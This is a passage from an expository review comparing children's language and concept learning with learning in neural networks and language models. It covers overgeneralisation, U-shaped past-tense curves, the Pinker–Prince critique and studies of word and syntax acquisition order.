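When inputs are uncorrelated, a shallow network that starts from zero never predicts that salmon fly, because it learns the same share of every mode at each moment and the three terms cancel. Saxe and colleagues' proof that shallow networks never show illusory correlations relies on this assumption about the inputs. With the overlapping inputs of the earlier example, a shallow network also learns the broad distinctions first, and its score for "the salmon flies" rises to 0.19 at about 1.1τ before falling. So even if children made exactly these errors, that would not show that they learn as a deep network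 does.

### Overgeneralisation in language models

Jones and McClelland found the same rise and fall in their small transformer. Of the four plants in its training sentences, only the pine has no leaves. The probability that the model gave to "leaves" after "pine has" first rose and then fell. The fall began just as the model started to learn the mode that mainly separates the pine from the oak, which fits the theory that this mode supplies the correction. This is one exception in a model whose data fit in a small table, but the error appeared without anyone building it in.

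Larger language models also extend properties too far, and in them the error can last. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) tested ten sizes of Pythia and two of OLMo 3 on 199 pairs of a category and a feature, such as airplanes and "fast". Some pairs were stereotypes about nationalities or genders. For each pair, it measured the probability a model gave the feature word, relative to the model's most likely next word, after openings like "Airplanes are" and "Airplanes with broken engines are". A model passes a comparison between openings if this relative probability is higher where it should be. Random answers would pass about half the time.

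| Expected order | Example | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful detail above plain category | Strong engines above plain airplanes | 82% in the smallest Pythia, about 50% in the largest models |
| Plain category at least about equal to irrelevant detail | Plain airplanes, red airplanes | 71% in the smallest Pythia, up to 95.5% in larger ones |
| Irrelevant detail above weakening detail | Red airplanes above broken engines | 45–58% |
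| Weakening detail above contradiction | Broken engines above slow airplanes | 10–24% |

The third comparison is the clearest sign of overgeneralisation, because models of every size predicted "fast" about as readily for airplanes with broken engines as for red ones. Scores in the second row rise with model size, but this may not reflect better understanding, since a model can pass that comparison by learning the sentence "airplanes are fast" and failing to extend it to red airplanes. The results in the last row are so far below chance that a lack of knowledge probably doesn't fully explain them. Opposites often occur together in text, so the word "slow" may itself make "fast" more likely.

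Mun and colleagues then looked for explanations in the models' training text, but most of the correlations were weak. Only two remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Pythia-12B did slightly better on pairs whose words often occur in the same documents, and OLMo 3 32B did slightly better on pairs that often appear in helpful contexts, such as an oven kept hot with charcoal. Plain repetition tended to go with worse results, though not reliably.

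To test cause and effect, researchers trained small models from scratch on children's stories, plus added stories about two invented categories, "valins", who are poor, and "pezzdens", which are fast. They varied how the added stories expressed each link. When these stories only repeated the rule plainly, the model preserved the rule despite an irrelevant detail in the test sentence 90% of the time. But helpful details strengthened its prediction, compared with the plain sentence, only 3% of the time. When the added stories contained only exceptions, the model largely failed to learn the rule. A mixture of plain statements, examples, exceptions and contexts gave the best overall pass rate, 51%, about four points above plain repetition. Presenting the same material from easy to hard did not clearly help.

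The wording of the tests may matter as well. The model trained only on repetitions still passed the third comparison at least 86% of the time, although its added stories never described a valin who wasn't poor. It may have passed simply because the longer phrases with weakening details were less familiar to it.

These pass rates come from finished models or from the last quarter of training, so they show overgeneralisation that remains, unlike the salmon error, which disappears by itself. Running the same tests on Pythia's earlier checkpoints could show whether some of the errors were once worse, and whether others appeared only after the model had learned the rule.

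### Other explanations of the children's answers

Young children sometimes say yes to questions they don't understand, so a "yes" to "Do worms have bones?" could be a guess. But the children in Gelman's studies probably weren't saying yes out of habit. In one interview, more than half of the 3- and 4-year-olds said no when asked whether butterflies, worms and fish grow, though they agreed that horses and cats do. In the interview about insides, the children had to come up with the word "bones" themselves. They answered readily about animals and hesitated over dolls and balls, which they presumably knew better than elephants. None of this tests the worm question directly, but children who were guessing would be unlikely to answer so consistently.

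It is harder to rule out that the children meant something else by "bones". Carey (1988), in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, describes a preschool child who would not call small worms "babies". She interprets him as thinking that worms do so little that a small one could hardly do less than a big one. When his mother pressed him, he replied that one might as well call small rocks baby rocks. For him, "baby" apparently meant less capable rather than young. A child could similarly use "bones" for whatever holds an animal together from inside, and then "worms have bones" would be nearly true. In the interviews about insides, at least one child listed bones on the outside of a person, and at least one put bones inside a puppet.

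The child who denied that the figurine had feet may likewise have meant that it had no real feet. An experimenter could find out what a child means by "bones" by asking her to choose between pictures of an animal's insides, or to say what would happen if she squeezed a worm.

The most serious rival explanation is that children infer that worms have bones from a theory about animals. Gelman proposes that even very young children assume that things that move by themselves have something inside that makes them move. A child who knows that people and cats have bones may then reason that a worm, which also moves by itself, must have them too. On this view, the mistake comes from a sensible inference rather than from a failure to tell animals apart. Massey's later work gives this view some support. Preschoolers chose different pictures when she asked which things looked alike than when she asked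 which could climb a hill by themselves, so they were not relying on overall resemblance alone. Rumelhart's network might also answer the two questions differently, because it has a separate input for the kind of question.

The two explanations are difficult to separate in the case of bones. The network's training data include the fact that the salmon cannot fly, but a child usually has no evidence about whether a worm has bones. Any learner with a gap in its data could reasonably extend what it knows about other animals. Legs are a better test, since a child can see that a worm has none.

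Children's beliefs about growth are harder for the simple network account to explain. In the four-item example, growing is the first property that the network assigns to everything, yet many children said that worms don't grow, while agreeing that they can move. Some explained that an animal was too small to grow. Gelman takes this as a sign that the children had a theory of movement but not yet one of biology. Adding size to the network's data might reproduce the children's answers, but Marcus and Keil (2008), in *Concepts, correlations, and some challenges for connectionist cognition*, object that network models of this kind are "seriously underconstrained".

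The accounts make different predictions. If Gelman is right, children should attribute legs and bones, which are involved in movement, to other animals more readily than fur, even if equally many of the animals they know have each. In the network, only the pattern of shared properties matters. The network account also predicts that a child's belief that worms have legs will first strengthen and then fade as she learns to tell worms from other animals. To detect that rise, researchers would need to interview the same children at several ages. Johnson and Carey (1998), in *Knowledge enrichment and conceptual change in folkbiology*, argue that the concepts of person and animal themselves change between the ages of 4 and 10. If a new understanding of biology removes the errors, a child's answers about bones, growth and babies should change at around the same time, even though she learned the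 individual facts at different ages.

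## U-shaped learning curves

Performance follows a U-shaped curve when it starts well, gets worse and then recovers. For example, a child may say "went" at two, "goed" at three and "went" again some years later. In a sense, the small network that briefly predicted that salmon fly also followed a U-shaped curve, but it was right at first only because it had learned nothing yet. A child's early "went" looks more like knowledge, so the later switch to "goed" needs an explanation. Psychologists and linguists have argued about the explanation since the 1980s, mostly over the English past tense.

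### How often children say "goed"

Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", but about 180 are irregular. Overregularisation means adding "-ed" to an irregular verb, as in "goed" or "comed". Children seldom hear such forms from adults, so they must have picked up a general pattern. They also apply it to invented verbs. When children are told that a man likes to "rick" and did so yesterday, they readily say that he "ricked".

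Marcus, Ullman and colleagues (1990), in *Overregularization*, found no stage in which the regular form replaces the correct one, although textbooks often describe such a stage. They examined 11,514 irregular past-tense forms from recordings of 69 children. Among the 25 children with individual records, the median child overregularised 2.5% of these forms, and only three exceeded 8%. The published version, *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), covers 83 children and gives the same median. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) gives a somewhat higher range of 5% to 10%, based on studies of English, German and Spanish.

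Marcus and colleagues followed four children especially closely:

| Child | Overall rate | Worst month | Correct irregular forms before the first error | Overregularised verbs the child had got right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2% | 6% | 424 | 15 of 23 |
| Sarah | 3% | 12% | 253 | 15 of 26 |
| Eve | 7% | 21% | 8 | 3 of 9 |
| Abe | 23% | about 50% | recordings began too late | recordings began too late |

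The long error-free runs are the best evidence that children get worse. If Adam had been as likely to make an error at the start as he was later, the chance of 424 correct forms in a row would have been about 0.0006. The same chance for Sarah's run was 0.0004, but Eve's eight correct forms are too few to show anything either way. Sarah's first recorded error was "heared", at 2 years and 10 months, and Adam's came a month later, but Eve was already saying "falled" at 1 year and 10 months.

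The recovery is very slow. Adam and Sarah were still making errors at about the same rate when their recordings ended, soon after they turned five. In other samples, the rate was 2.8% in first-graders and about 0.8% in fourth-graders. For most children, then, the curve looks more like a small drop followed by a long, gradual rise than a U.

Michael Maratsos objected in *More overregularizations after all* (2000) that overall rates would be low for most children even if "comed" were a genuine alternative in their grammar. He found substantial periods of overregularisation in Abe, Adam and Sarah. The objection has force because a few very common verbs dominate any sample of speech. Abe made only 3 errors in 280 attempts at "said", but he got "came" wrong 54 times out of 73 and "heard" 27 times out of 38. If each of his 66 verbs counts equally, his average error rate is about 49% instead of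 23%. The rates for his rare verbs are unreliable (he used "swim" only twice in the past tense), but the gap is large. The overall rate measures how often a listener hears an error, so it is a poor guide to how well a child knows a typical irregular verb.

The rate also depends on how it is measured. Kuczaj, who was Abe's father, gave children a verb and asked for its past tense. They overregularised 29% of the time at ages 3 and 4, 49% at 5 and 6, and only 1% at 7 and 8. This dip is much deeper than in everyday speech. Marcus and colleagues suspect that hearing the plain form, such as "swing", makes "swinged" more likely. In Abe's conversations, an adult had just used the plain form of the verb before 10.4% of his overregularisations, but before only 4.4% of his correct uses of the same verbs.

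### A network with a dip

In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland built a network that seemed to reproduce the whole sequence without any explicit rules. Until then, nearly everyone had assumed that these errors required a mental rule, "add -ed". The network's input was the sound of a verb's stem, its output was the sound of the past tense, and a single layer of adjustable weights connected the two.

Words vary in length, but the network had a fixed number of units, so Rumelhart and McClelland broke each word into overlapping groups of three sounds, called Wickelphones. In an example from Kirov and Cotterell's *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018), "cat" becomes "start-c-a", "c-a-t" and "a-t-end". The network then replaced each sound in a group with general features, such as "vowel" or "stop consonant". There were fewer of these feature triples, called Wickelfeatures, than Wickelphones,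 and similar words shared more of them. To turn the output back into a word, the researchers listed likely candidates by hand, such as "break", "broke", "brake" and "braked", and chose the one that fitted best.

The network first trained on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, going through them ten times. Then 410 more verbs were added, which made 80% of the set regular, and the network went through the full set 190 times. It learned the first ten verbs well, began to overregularise as soon as the new verbs were added, and then gradually recovered.

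A much simpler learner shows why the jump matters. Its score for adding "-ed" to a verb is the sum of two weights, one shared by all verbs and one specific to that verb. The score should be 1 for regular verbs and 0 for irregular ones. If the learner starts from zero and masters eight irregular and two regular verbs by gradient descent, the shared weight ends up at 2/11, or about 0.18. The weight for "go" is −0.18, so its score is 0. When the other 410 verbs are added, errors on all of them adjust the shared weight, which quickly climbs to about 0.8. Only errors on "go" adjust the weight for "go", so the verb's score rises to about 0.62, and the learner produces "goed" until that weight has fallen far enough.

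If the same learner had started with all 420 verbs, the score for "go" would have risen to about 0.8 almost immediately and then fallen. The learner would still have overregularised, but without the early period of correct answers.

### Pinker and Prince's objections

Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a long rebuttal in 1988. By their estimate, the network's strongest response was the correct past tense for only about 67% of verbs. It produced blends such as "ated", which children rarely produce, and often treated regular verbs as irregular, turning "ping" into "pang". They also objected to how the network coded words. "Slit" and "silt" contain the same sounds but share no Wickelphones, while two different words in the Australian language Oykangand, *algal* and *algalgal*, have exactly the same ones.

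They objected to the dip because nothing like the network's jump from 10 verbs to 420 happens to children. Children's vocabulary usually starts growing quickly at around 18 months, which is more than a year too early to explain Adam's and Sarah's first errors, although Eve said "falled" only four months after that age. About half the verbs in Adam's, Eve's and Sarah's vocabulary lists were regular before, during and after the first errors. Only 20% to 30% of the verbs in parents' speech were regular, compared with 80% in the second phase of the network's training.

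That last comparison depends on how one counts. *How do we get there?* (2022) gives figures for the past-tense verbs that the parents of eight children used. Only 17% of the 411 different verbs were irregular, but they accounted for 73% of uses. Parents' speech is therefore about as regular as Rumelhart and McClelland's second phase if each verb is counted once. If the simple learner met verbs as often as parents use them, with 27% of uses regular, its shared weight would settle near 0.27 instead of 0.8, and "go" would hardly be at risk of being over-regularised. Kirov and Cotterell cite evidence that people generalise sound patterns by the number of different words that show them, which favours counting each verb once. But this does not justify the sudden jump, since the regular verbs were in the parents' speech all along.

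Pinker and Prince's vocabulary lists also had a weakness, as Sampson pointed out. Small samples miss rare verbs, and rare verbs are mostly regular, so the lists could have hidden a growing share of regular verbs. Marcus and colleagues therefore checked parents' speech, children's speech and children's estimated vocabularies. Overregularisation did not follow an increase in the number or proportion of regular verbs in any of them.

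### Later networks

Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman tried to model the learning curve without the jump in vocabulary size. They trained networks on artificial verbs, at first with a fixed vocabulary and later with one that grew gradually. They also questioned whether children go through one large dip in accuracy. In their view, a child wavers between right and wrong forms of individual verbs, a pattern they called a "micro" U.

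Marcus and colleagues doubted that the networks reproduced children's U-shaped learning. With the fixed vocabulary, the networks' accuracy started far below 100% and rose with small dips. In the later work, Plunkett and Marchman counted any verb that was right once and then wrong once as U-shaped, although coin flips would often produce the same pattern. The later network also never overregularised the verbs it learned first, whereas Adam and Sarah made errors on many verbs they had previously got right.

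Kirov and Cotterell revisited the debate using an encoder–decoder, a type of network developed for machine translation. One part reads the stem sound by sound, and the other produces the past tense in the same way, so the network does not need Wickelphones. They used 4,039 English verbs, held out a fifth of them and trained the network on each remaining verb once per epoch. It learned 99.8% of the training verbs and scored 98.9% on regular verbs in the final test set. Its errors on unfamiliar irregular verbs were overregularisations such as "throwed", and it produced no blends like "ated".

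This answers most of the complaints about accuracy, but the large U did not appear. Kirov and Cotterell never changed the training set, and they found only individual verbs that wavered between correct and incorrect forms. For "cling", the network gave "clinged" at epoch 5, "clung" at 11, "cling" at 13, "clinged" at 14 and "clung" at 18. "Catch" also wavered, but "catched" is not among the errors they list for it. The objection about coin flips applies here too. Showing that the wavering is more than noise would require finding the same verbs going wrong at similar times in networks with different random starting weights. Only 4% of the verbs were irregular, compared with 17% of the distinct verbs in parents' speech, so the regular pattern was stronger than it is for a child.

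More recent work has concentrated on fairer tests. Kodner and Khalifa (2022), in *SIGMORPHON–UniMorph 2022 Shared Task 0*, describe a contest in which networks learned from speech addressed to children. The organisers compared the results with what is known of how children learn the English past tense and German and Arabic plurals. Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating learning trajectories of neural morphology acquisition models*, still considered it uncertain whether such networks are good models of children. They blame much of the confusion on inconsistent training and evaluation. One inconsistency is in the choice of children's data for comparison. All these networks receive the stem and have to supply the past tense, so the fair comparison is with Kuczaj's rates of 29% and 49%, not the 2.5% in everyday speech.

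### Four causes of a dip

The debate has mixed up several reasons why a learner's score might fall and recover. They can act together, but they leave different traces.

| Cause | How the dip comes about | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A strong regularity learned before its exceptions | The learner applies a common pattern to everything until it has learned the exceptions | Errors appear even when the data never change, and are worst for rare exceptions |
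| A change in the data | New examples alter weights on which older answers depend | The dip disappears when the data stay the same |
| A switch of strategy | The learner starts to use a new method, such as a rule | Related skills change at the same time, although the data have not changed |
| An artefact of the measure | The early score does not reflect knowledge, or the score leaves out some errors | The dip disappears under another reasonable measure |

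The jump in vocabulary clearly contributed to the dip in Rumelhart and McClelland's network. For children, the evidence is against a change in the speech they hear. A change in what they take in is harder to rule out, because a two-year-old may retain only the most common verbs even when that speech stays the same.

Marcus and colleagues propose that children at first rely on memory and later add a rule that can form the past tense of any verb. A remembered irregular form blocks the rule, but if the child doesn't recall it in time, the rule applies and produces errors such as "comed". Adults do the same with unfamiliar verbs. Most people would say that the past tense of the old verb "shend", meaning "to shame", is "shended", but the correct form is "shent". Children begin making these errors when they stop saying things like "Yesterday I walk" and start marking the past tense of regular verbs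 reliably, which fits this account.

The errors are also rarer for verbs that parents often use in the past tense. That doesn't help choose between the explanations, because any learner with weak knowledge of rare exceptions would show the same pattern. The effect of similar-sounding verbs is more informative. If one set of weights handled all verbs, children should add "-ed" more often to irregular verbs that sound like many regular ones. Marcus and colleagues found no such effect, although children made fewer errors on irregular verbs that sound like other irregular verbs. The lack of an effect from regular verbs is probably their best evidence for a separate rule.

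However, children keep using the old forms beside the new ones, sometimes within moments of each other, so "switch" is too strong a word. Abe began a story with "Daddy comed" and went on to say that a doctor "came". It is also unclear whether children need a long period of collecting regular verbs before they overregularise. Adam produced 31 regular past forms over seven months before his first error, but for two other children, Naomi and April, the first recorded overregularisation came a few days before the first regular form.

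A strong regularity could produce the errors without the learner adopting a new method, but it does not easily explain the early success. The transformers that Wang and colleagues trained overgeneralised from the beginning and did so less later, so they showed the bottom and right-hand side of the U but not the left. The left side might still appear if some exceptions were common enough for the learner to pick them up before the rule. "Went" is a good candidate because it is far more frequent in ordinary text than most regular past forms.

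The left side of the children's curve also depends on the choice of measure. Marcus and colleagues leave out cases where a child uses the plain verb, as in "Yesterday I come". Suppose that in ten sentences about the past a young child says "come" seven times and "came" three times. She has made no overregularisation errors, so she scores 100% on their measure. A year later she says "came" 95 times and "comed" 5 times, so her score drops to 95%. If plain forms count as errors, she has improved from 30% to 95%, and there is no dip. Marcus and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that knowing *whether* to mark the past is a separate skill from knowing *how*. This seems right for a question about rules and exceptions, but the second measure better reflects how well a child speaks about the past. A comparison between children and a network has to use the same measure for both.

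### When singular verbs get worse

GPT-2 offers a clearer example of accuracy dipping while the training data stays the same. Evanson and colleagues trained 48 copies of the model from scratch and tested verb agreement separately for singular and plural cases. Accuracy on plural verbs rose sharply at the start and then dropped, while accuracy on singular verbs fell and then rose. The models had begun with a bias towards plural verbs.

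The bias probably comes from word frequency. In English, the plural form "walk" is also the infinitive and the form that follows "I" and "you", so it is more common than "walks". A model that has learned how common each form is, but does not yet use the subject, will choose "walk" every time, scoring 100% on plural cases and 0% on singular ones. The model has learned a strong regularity before it can tell where it doesn't apply, much as Jones and McClelland's transformer learned base rates first.

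Unlike a child's early use of "went", a model's initial accuracy does not reflect learning. With random weights, the model picks the right verb about half the time by chance. Its accuracy on singular cases then falls below chance because of something it has learned. Averaging accuracy over singular and plural cases can hide this fall, because a model fully biased toward the plural averages 50%, the same as an untrained one.

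The models overcame the bias in simple sentences, but in questions and nested clauses it lasted throughout training, so performance on those declined without recovering. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar decline in a small GPT-2 trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. The model's performance on one of 67 grammar tests, a test of reflexive pronouns such as "himself", improved early in training and then fell well below chance. More training might have reversed the decline, but the curve is not U-shaped until performance recovers.

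### Naming errors

Children's accuracy with their first words can also follow a U-shaped curve. At first they rarely call things by the wrong name. Errors become more common as their vocabulary starts to grow quickly, and then decline. A child who used to name a horse correctly may call it "dog" for a while.

She may know the word but retrieve the wrong one from a vocabulary that has suddenly grown. In that case she should still point to the horse when asked. If she points to a dog as well, her understanding of the word has probably changed too. Some of the rise may also be an artefact, because a child who tries to name more things has more chances to be wrong. Researchers should therefore count errors per attempt, preferably for words the child already used before the rise began.

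### What small language models have been tested on

Language models could provide a better test than the older networks, since they learn verbs from sentences and don't need to be given the stem. However, "goed" is weak evidence of a rule in a model trained on web text, because the model may just be repeating something it has read. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) looked for the overregularised forms of 92 irregular verbs in the text used to train GPT-2 and found all of them.

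Models trained on child-sized amounts of text avoid some of this problem, although transcripts of family conversations can contain the children's own errors. BabyLM, a yearly competition for such models, includes a test that compares models' past-tense choices for invented verbs with people's. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), the correlation was near zero or negative for every model trained on dialogue. But the best fine-tuned version scored only 56% on a standard set of grammar tests, where guessing would score 50%. Models this weak may not have learned the regular past-tense pattern well enough to overapply it.

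Larger models have the opposite problem. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) followed word forms through the checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo. In Pythia, the preference for correct forms began to grow before 100 million tokens and levelled off at between 1 and 10 billion, far more than a child hears. The averaged curves show no clear dip, but the tests could hardly have revealed overregularisation, because the wrong answers were forms like "break" for "broken" and never "breaked". The paper describes a U-shape across models of different sizes. Two smaller Pythia models and the largest one preferred "happiness" to "happy" after "Smiles indicate", while the 6.9-billion-parameter model did not. This pattern comes from one test item and doesn't show whether any model got worse during its own training.

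None of these experiments measures the size or timing of a past-tense dip in a child-scale model, so it remains open whether either matches children's. The materials for a proper test exist. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) requires entrants to submit intermediate checkpoints, partly so that researchers can compare models' learning with children's. One could remove every "goed" and "comed" from the training text, then track the probabilities of each verb's forms, such as "went", "goed" and "go" after "Yesterday she". Training one copy of the model on the text in its normal order and another with the regular verbs held back until later would show how much of any dip comes from a change in the data. A child-like result would be a long period in which "went" is more probable than "goed", followed by errors on verbs the model had already learned, with the highest error rates on rare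 verbs.

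## Children and language models compared

Direct comparisons between children and language models mostly concern words and grammar, because a language model can't handle a toy or look longer at a new picture. Researchers have found some agreement in the order in which the two learn grammar, but very little in the order in which they learn single words.

### Three kinds of sentence

Evanson and colleagues, whose experiment later comparisons often cite, trained 48 small GPT-2 models on the same 181 megabytes of Wikipedia text, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the text. By the end of training, all 48 scored above chance on 64 of the 96 probes. A larger GPT-2 trained on 40 gigabytes of text scored above chance on 93, so the small models probably failed more because of their size and training data than because of the kind of network.

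The models learned these 64 skills in similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.743 between pairs of models. The models also improved on the skills in parallel. Evanson and colleagues divided the probes into early, middle and late groups, and in all three groups, scores on 95% of the probes were improving within the first 300 steps, though more slowly for the late skills. But an early rise in scores doesn't prove that a model has started to learn the construction itself, because learning which words are common, or which often appear next to each other, could raise scores on many probes at once.

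The data on children came from a 2021 study by Naama Friedmann and colleagues, who sorted 11 structures in the speech of the 54 Hebrew-speaking children into three stages. Evanson and colleagues found a matching probe for only one structure per stage:

| Stage | What the child had to say | Where the model had to choose the right verb form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A simple sentence with the subject before the verb | A simple sentence |
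| 2 | A question with a word like "what" | A question |
| 3 | A relative clause, as in "The boy that I saw sang" | A sentence with a relative clause |

Of the 48 models, 46 passed the three probes in the children's order. Evanson and colleagues calculate the probability of this by chance as (1/6)⁴⁶, or about 10⁻³⁶. But this treats the models as independent tests, and they share an architecture and a training text, so if one learns the structures in a certain order, the others probably will too. The calculation shows that the models learn in the same order as one another, but their match with children still rests on a single order of three items, which would occur by chance one time in six. With probes for all 11 structures, a random order would put every structure in the right stage only once in 11,550 tries.

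The match also depends on the threshold for counting a probe as learned. It appears when Evanson and colleagues use a fixed threshold of 55%. When they instead use 90% of a model's final score on each probe, the simple-sentence probe is among the last learned, and a question probe that looks much harder is among the first. They suspect noise, because a model that ends with a low score on a probe can reach 90% of that score early by chance.

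The models passed the hardest of the three probes without learning the syntax. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", the verb must agree with "cat", but "lady" is also singular, so a model can choose "is" without identifying the subject. "The cat of the ladies is hungry" tests the syntax because the nouns differ in number. On mismatched sentences like this, the models did not beat chance for relative clauses and barely reached it for questions. Their passing score for relative clauses came from sentences in which the nouns matched. A model that only counted singular and plural nouns would get every matched sentence right and half of the mismatched ones, so it would score 75% on a probe with equal numbers of each, far above the threshold. The larger GPT-2 got more than 75% of the mismatched sentences right, so this kind of network can learn the syntax.

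The children's test may have been too easy as well, since a child might produce a structure by repeating a phrase she had memorised.

### Sounds before sentences

Children learn to tell apart the sounds of their language, called phonemes, before they can put sentences together. In *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) looked for the same sequence in Wav2Vec 2.0, a network that learns from recorded speech by filling in masked stretches.

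The probe measures how closely distances between a network's activity patterns match the distances linguists would expect. For two vowels, the expected distance is the number of ways the mouth forms them differently. For two nouns, it is the number of steps between them in WordNet, and for two words in a sentence, it is the number of links between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. The score is the rank correlation between the network's distances and the expected ones.

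In the models Orhan and colleagues tested, phoneme structure appeared first, then a weak noun structure, then syntax. Each step needed roughly ten times as much data as the one before. Phonemes needed about a billion words of training data, counting repeats of the same recordings, whereas a child hears about 10 million words in her first year. Orhan and colleagues estimate that their speech and text models need 100 to 10,000 times more data than children.

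The middle step is doubtful. The speech models' noun scores peaked at about 0.1, compared with 0.29 for the text model Pythia-1.4B and 0.41 for a larger text model, Llama 2 13B. Speech models trained on music, environmental sounds or French scored about as well on English nouns as those trained on English. Sound alone could explain this, since nouns that are close in WordNet can share a word, as "dog" and "hunting dog" do. To compare the three curves, Orhan and colleagues rescaled each one to run from its own minimum to its own maximum. As with a relative threshold, a skill that stops improving early, at a low level, can then be dated as early. They accept that it remains unresolved whether word meaning or syntax comes first.

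The evidence for syntax is better. Networks trained on other sounds also scored fairly well, but only because a chain linking each word to its neighbours roughly resembles a grammatical tree. Only the models trained on English matched the trees better than they matched the chain.

Only the speech model showed the full sequence, because the text models take tokens as input and could not be tested on phonemes. One might expect the same sequence from almost any learner that starts from sound, since it is difficult to recognise words without telling sounds apart. A more surprising match would be stronger evidence that children and networks learn in similar ways. The broad-to-fine order of categories is one candidate, but Orhan and colleagues did not find that semantic categories emerged one after another.

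Brain recordings may eventually allow a closer comparison of internal patterns in children and language models. *Emergence of Language in the Developing Brain* (2025) used recordings from more than 7,400 electrodes in 46 children, teenagers and adults, who listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* while under monitoring for epilepsy. The researchers used language models' internal patterns to help map how the brain's response to language develops. However, such recordings come only from patients who need the electrodes for medical reasons.

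### Whether grammar starts with classes or single items

Linguists disagree about how children learn to use verbs like "give" correctly. One view, associated with Steven Pinker and Lila Gleitman, is that children learn early that whole classes of verbs behave alike, and use this knowledge to learn new verbs. The other, associated with Michael Tomasello, is that children first remember how people use each verb, then gradually generalize as they notice similarities.

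*Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) summarises evidence that young children use general grammatical patterns and evidence that their grammar is tied to particular words. Young children can understand a sentence with an invented verb from its structure alone. They also extend patterns to words that don't allow them, saying "you can't happy me" much as they say "goed". But they often use a verb only with the nouns and sentence patterns they have heard it with, and they are slow to master even basic word order.

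Some of this conflict may come from differences in how children were tested. The experiments with invented verbs measure understanding, whereas the evidence for item-based learning comes largely from speech, and short recordings can make a child's speech look more restricted than it is. But understanding one invented verb in a favourable experiment doesn't show that a child has a general rule for every verb of that kind.

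A network allows a more direct test because researchers can follow the same verbs at every checkpoint. Jian and Manning used two pairs of verb classes. In the first, "to the" usually introduces a recipient after verbs like "give" and a place after verbs like "go". In the second, "with the" usually introduces a person after verbs like "speak" and a substance after verbs like "spray".

Researchers gave a small GPT-2 sentences that stopped just before the noun, averaged its predictions for each verb, and measured how much the predictions differed between verbs at 450 checkpoints over 400,000 training steps. Early in training, the predictions are nearly the same for every verb. If the model learned classes first, the predictions for verbs of giving should diverge from those for verbs of motion while "give" and "sell" still produce nearly the same predictions. If it learned single verbs first,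 the predictions for "give" and "sell" should diverge before those for the two classes do.

Verbs of giving and verbs of motion separated as classes about 50 training steps before the individual verbs did. In the other pair of classes, both separations happened at the same time. The difference between the classes peaked at step 3,000 in the first pair and step 1,000 in the second, while individual verbs kept diverging until training ended.

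Because the 50-step lead is short and appeared in only one of the two pairs, the results are better evidence against an item-first stage than for a class-first one. Class and item differences again appeared together in tests on relative clauses and on whether a verb takes an object. The relative clause results also gave the item-based view some support, because the model did not learn these clauses for all verbs at once. The typical verb in the "speak" class began to show the pattern at step 950, and the typical verb in the "give" class at step 1,900.

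To see what an item-first learner would do, Jian and Manning counted the words that occurred near each verb in growing amounts of text. The counts for verbs of the same class first became less similar and then more similar, a pattern GPT-2 never showed. But these counts are a rather weak stand-in for Tomasello's theory, because counts from a few sentences differ by chance even for two verbs that people use identically. A learner that stored examples and generalised by analogy might behave much more like GPT-2.

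The linear theory suggests that classes might come first because a pattern shared by many verbs has more support in the data than a pattern specific to one verb, as broad rules did in Wang and colleagues' artificial grammar. GPT-2 had no built-in verb classes, so its early use of them shows only that a learner can pick them up quickly from text. It does not support the stronger claim, made by some defenders of the class-first view, that children are born with such categories.

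Across three training runs, Jian and Manning's model learned which verbs take objects within 100 steps, verb classes after step 100, and relative clauses after step 1,000. They call this learning in sequence, whereas Evanson and colleagues found that skills improved in parallel. The two studies measure the timing of different events. Jian and Manning record when the model's predictions for two constructions begin to differ, which excludes general gains from learning common words. Both studies found that models learn relative clauses late, as children do, but in both cases this could be because relative clauses are rarer.

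Maturation may also influence the order in which children learn. *A Computational Operationalisation of Competing Maturational Theories of Syntactic Development* (2026) describes theories in which grammatical categories are innate but become available only at certain points in development. An ordinary language model has no such timetable, so the study uses a program that infers a grammar from sentences, and controls when each category becomes available while keeping the input the same. If several timetables led to equally good grammars, the order in which children learn would reveal little about which of them, if any, is innate.

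### Which words come first

The data on words are much richer, because parents have completed vocabulary checklists for thousands of children. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen followed 611 checklist words through the training of four language models, two of them transformers and two of an older type called LSTMs. They then tested which properties of a word predict when children and models learn it:

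| Property of the word | Children | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent | Earlier | Earlier |
| Found in longer sentences | Later | Later in three of the four models |
| Longer | Later | Earlier |
| More concrete | Earlier | No clear effect |
| Word class | Nouns early, function words last | Verbs and adjectives before nouns and function words in two models; no clear effect in the other two |

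Frequency alone explained 91% to 94% of the variation in when the models learned words, but only 1% of the variation for children. Adding the other four properties raised the figure for children to 43%. The 1% understates the role of frequency, because children learn some very common words, like "if", late, which hides the advantage of common words within each word class, but the difference is still large. The models' first words included "the", "of" and "and", while the children's included "ball", "mommy" and "woof". The last words the models learned included "kitty", "pancake" and "quack".

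The training text explains some of the difference between children and models. The models learned from over 850 million tokens of books and Wikipedia, where the word "pancake" is rare. The way Chang and Bergen measured learning may also matter. They tracked how well a model predicted a word in places where it belonged, which gives little evidence of whether the model would also avoid predicting the word where it didn't belong.

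Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, tested both explanations. They trained models on three datasets that resemble children's input to different degrees, and measured word knowledge in nine ways, including how the model treats a word in the wrong context and how close its predictions are to those of a larger model. Some measures never became stable enough to show reliably when a model learned a word. No measure produced a learning order that correlated strongly with children's.

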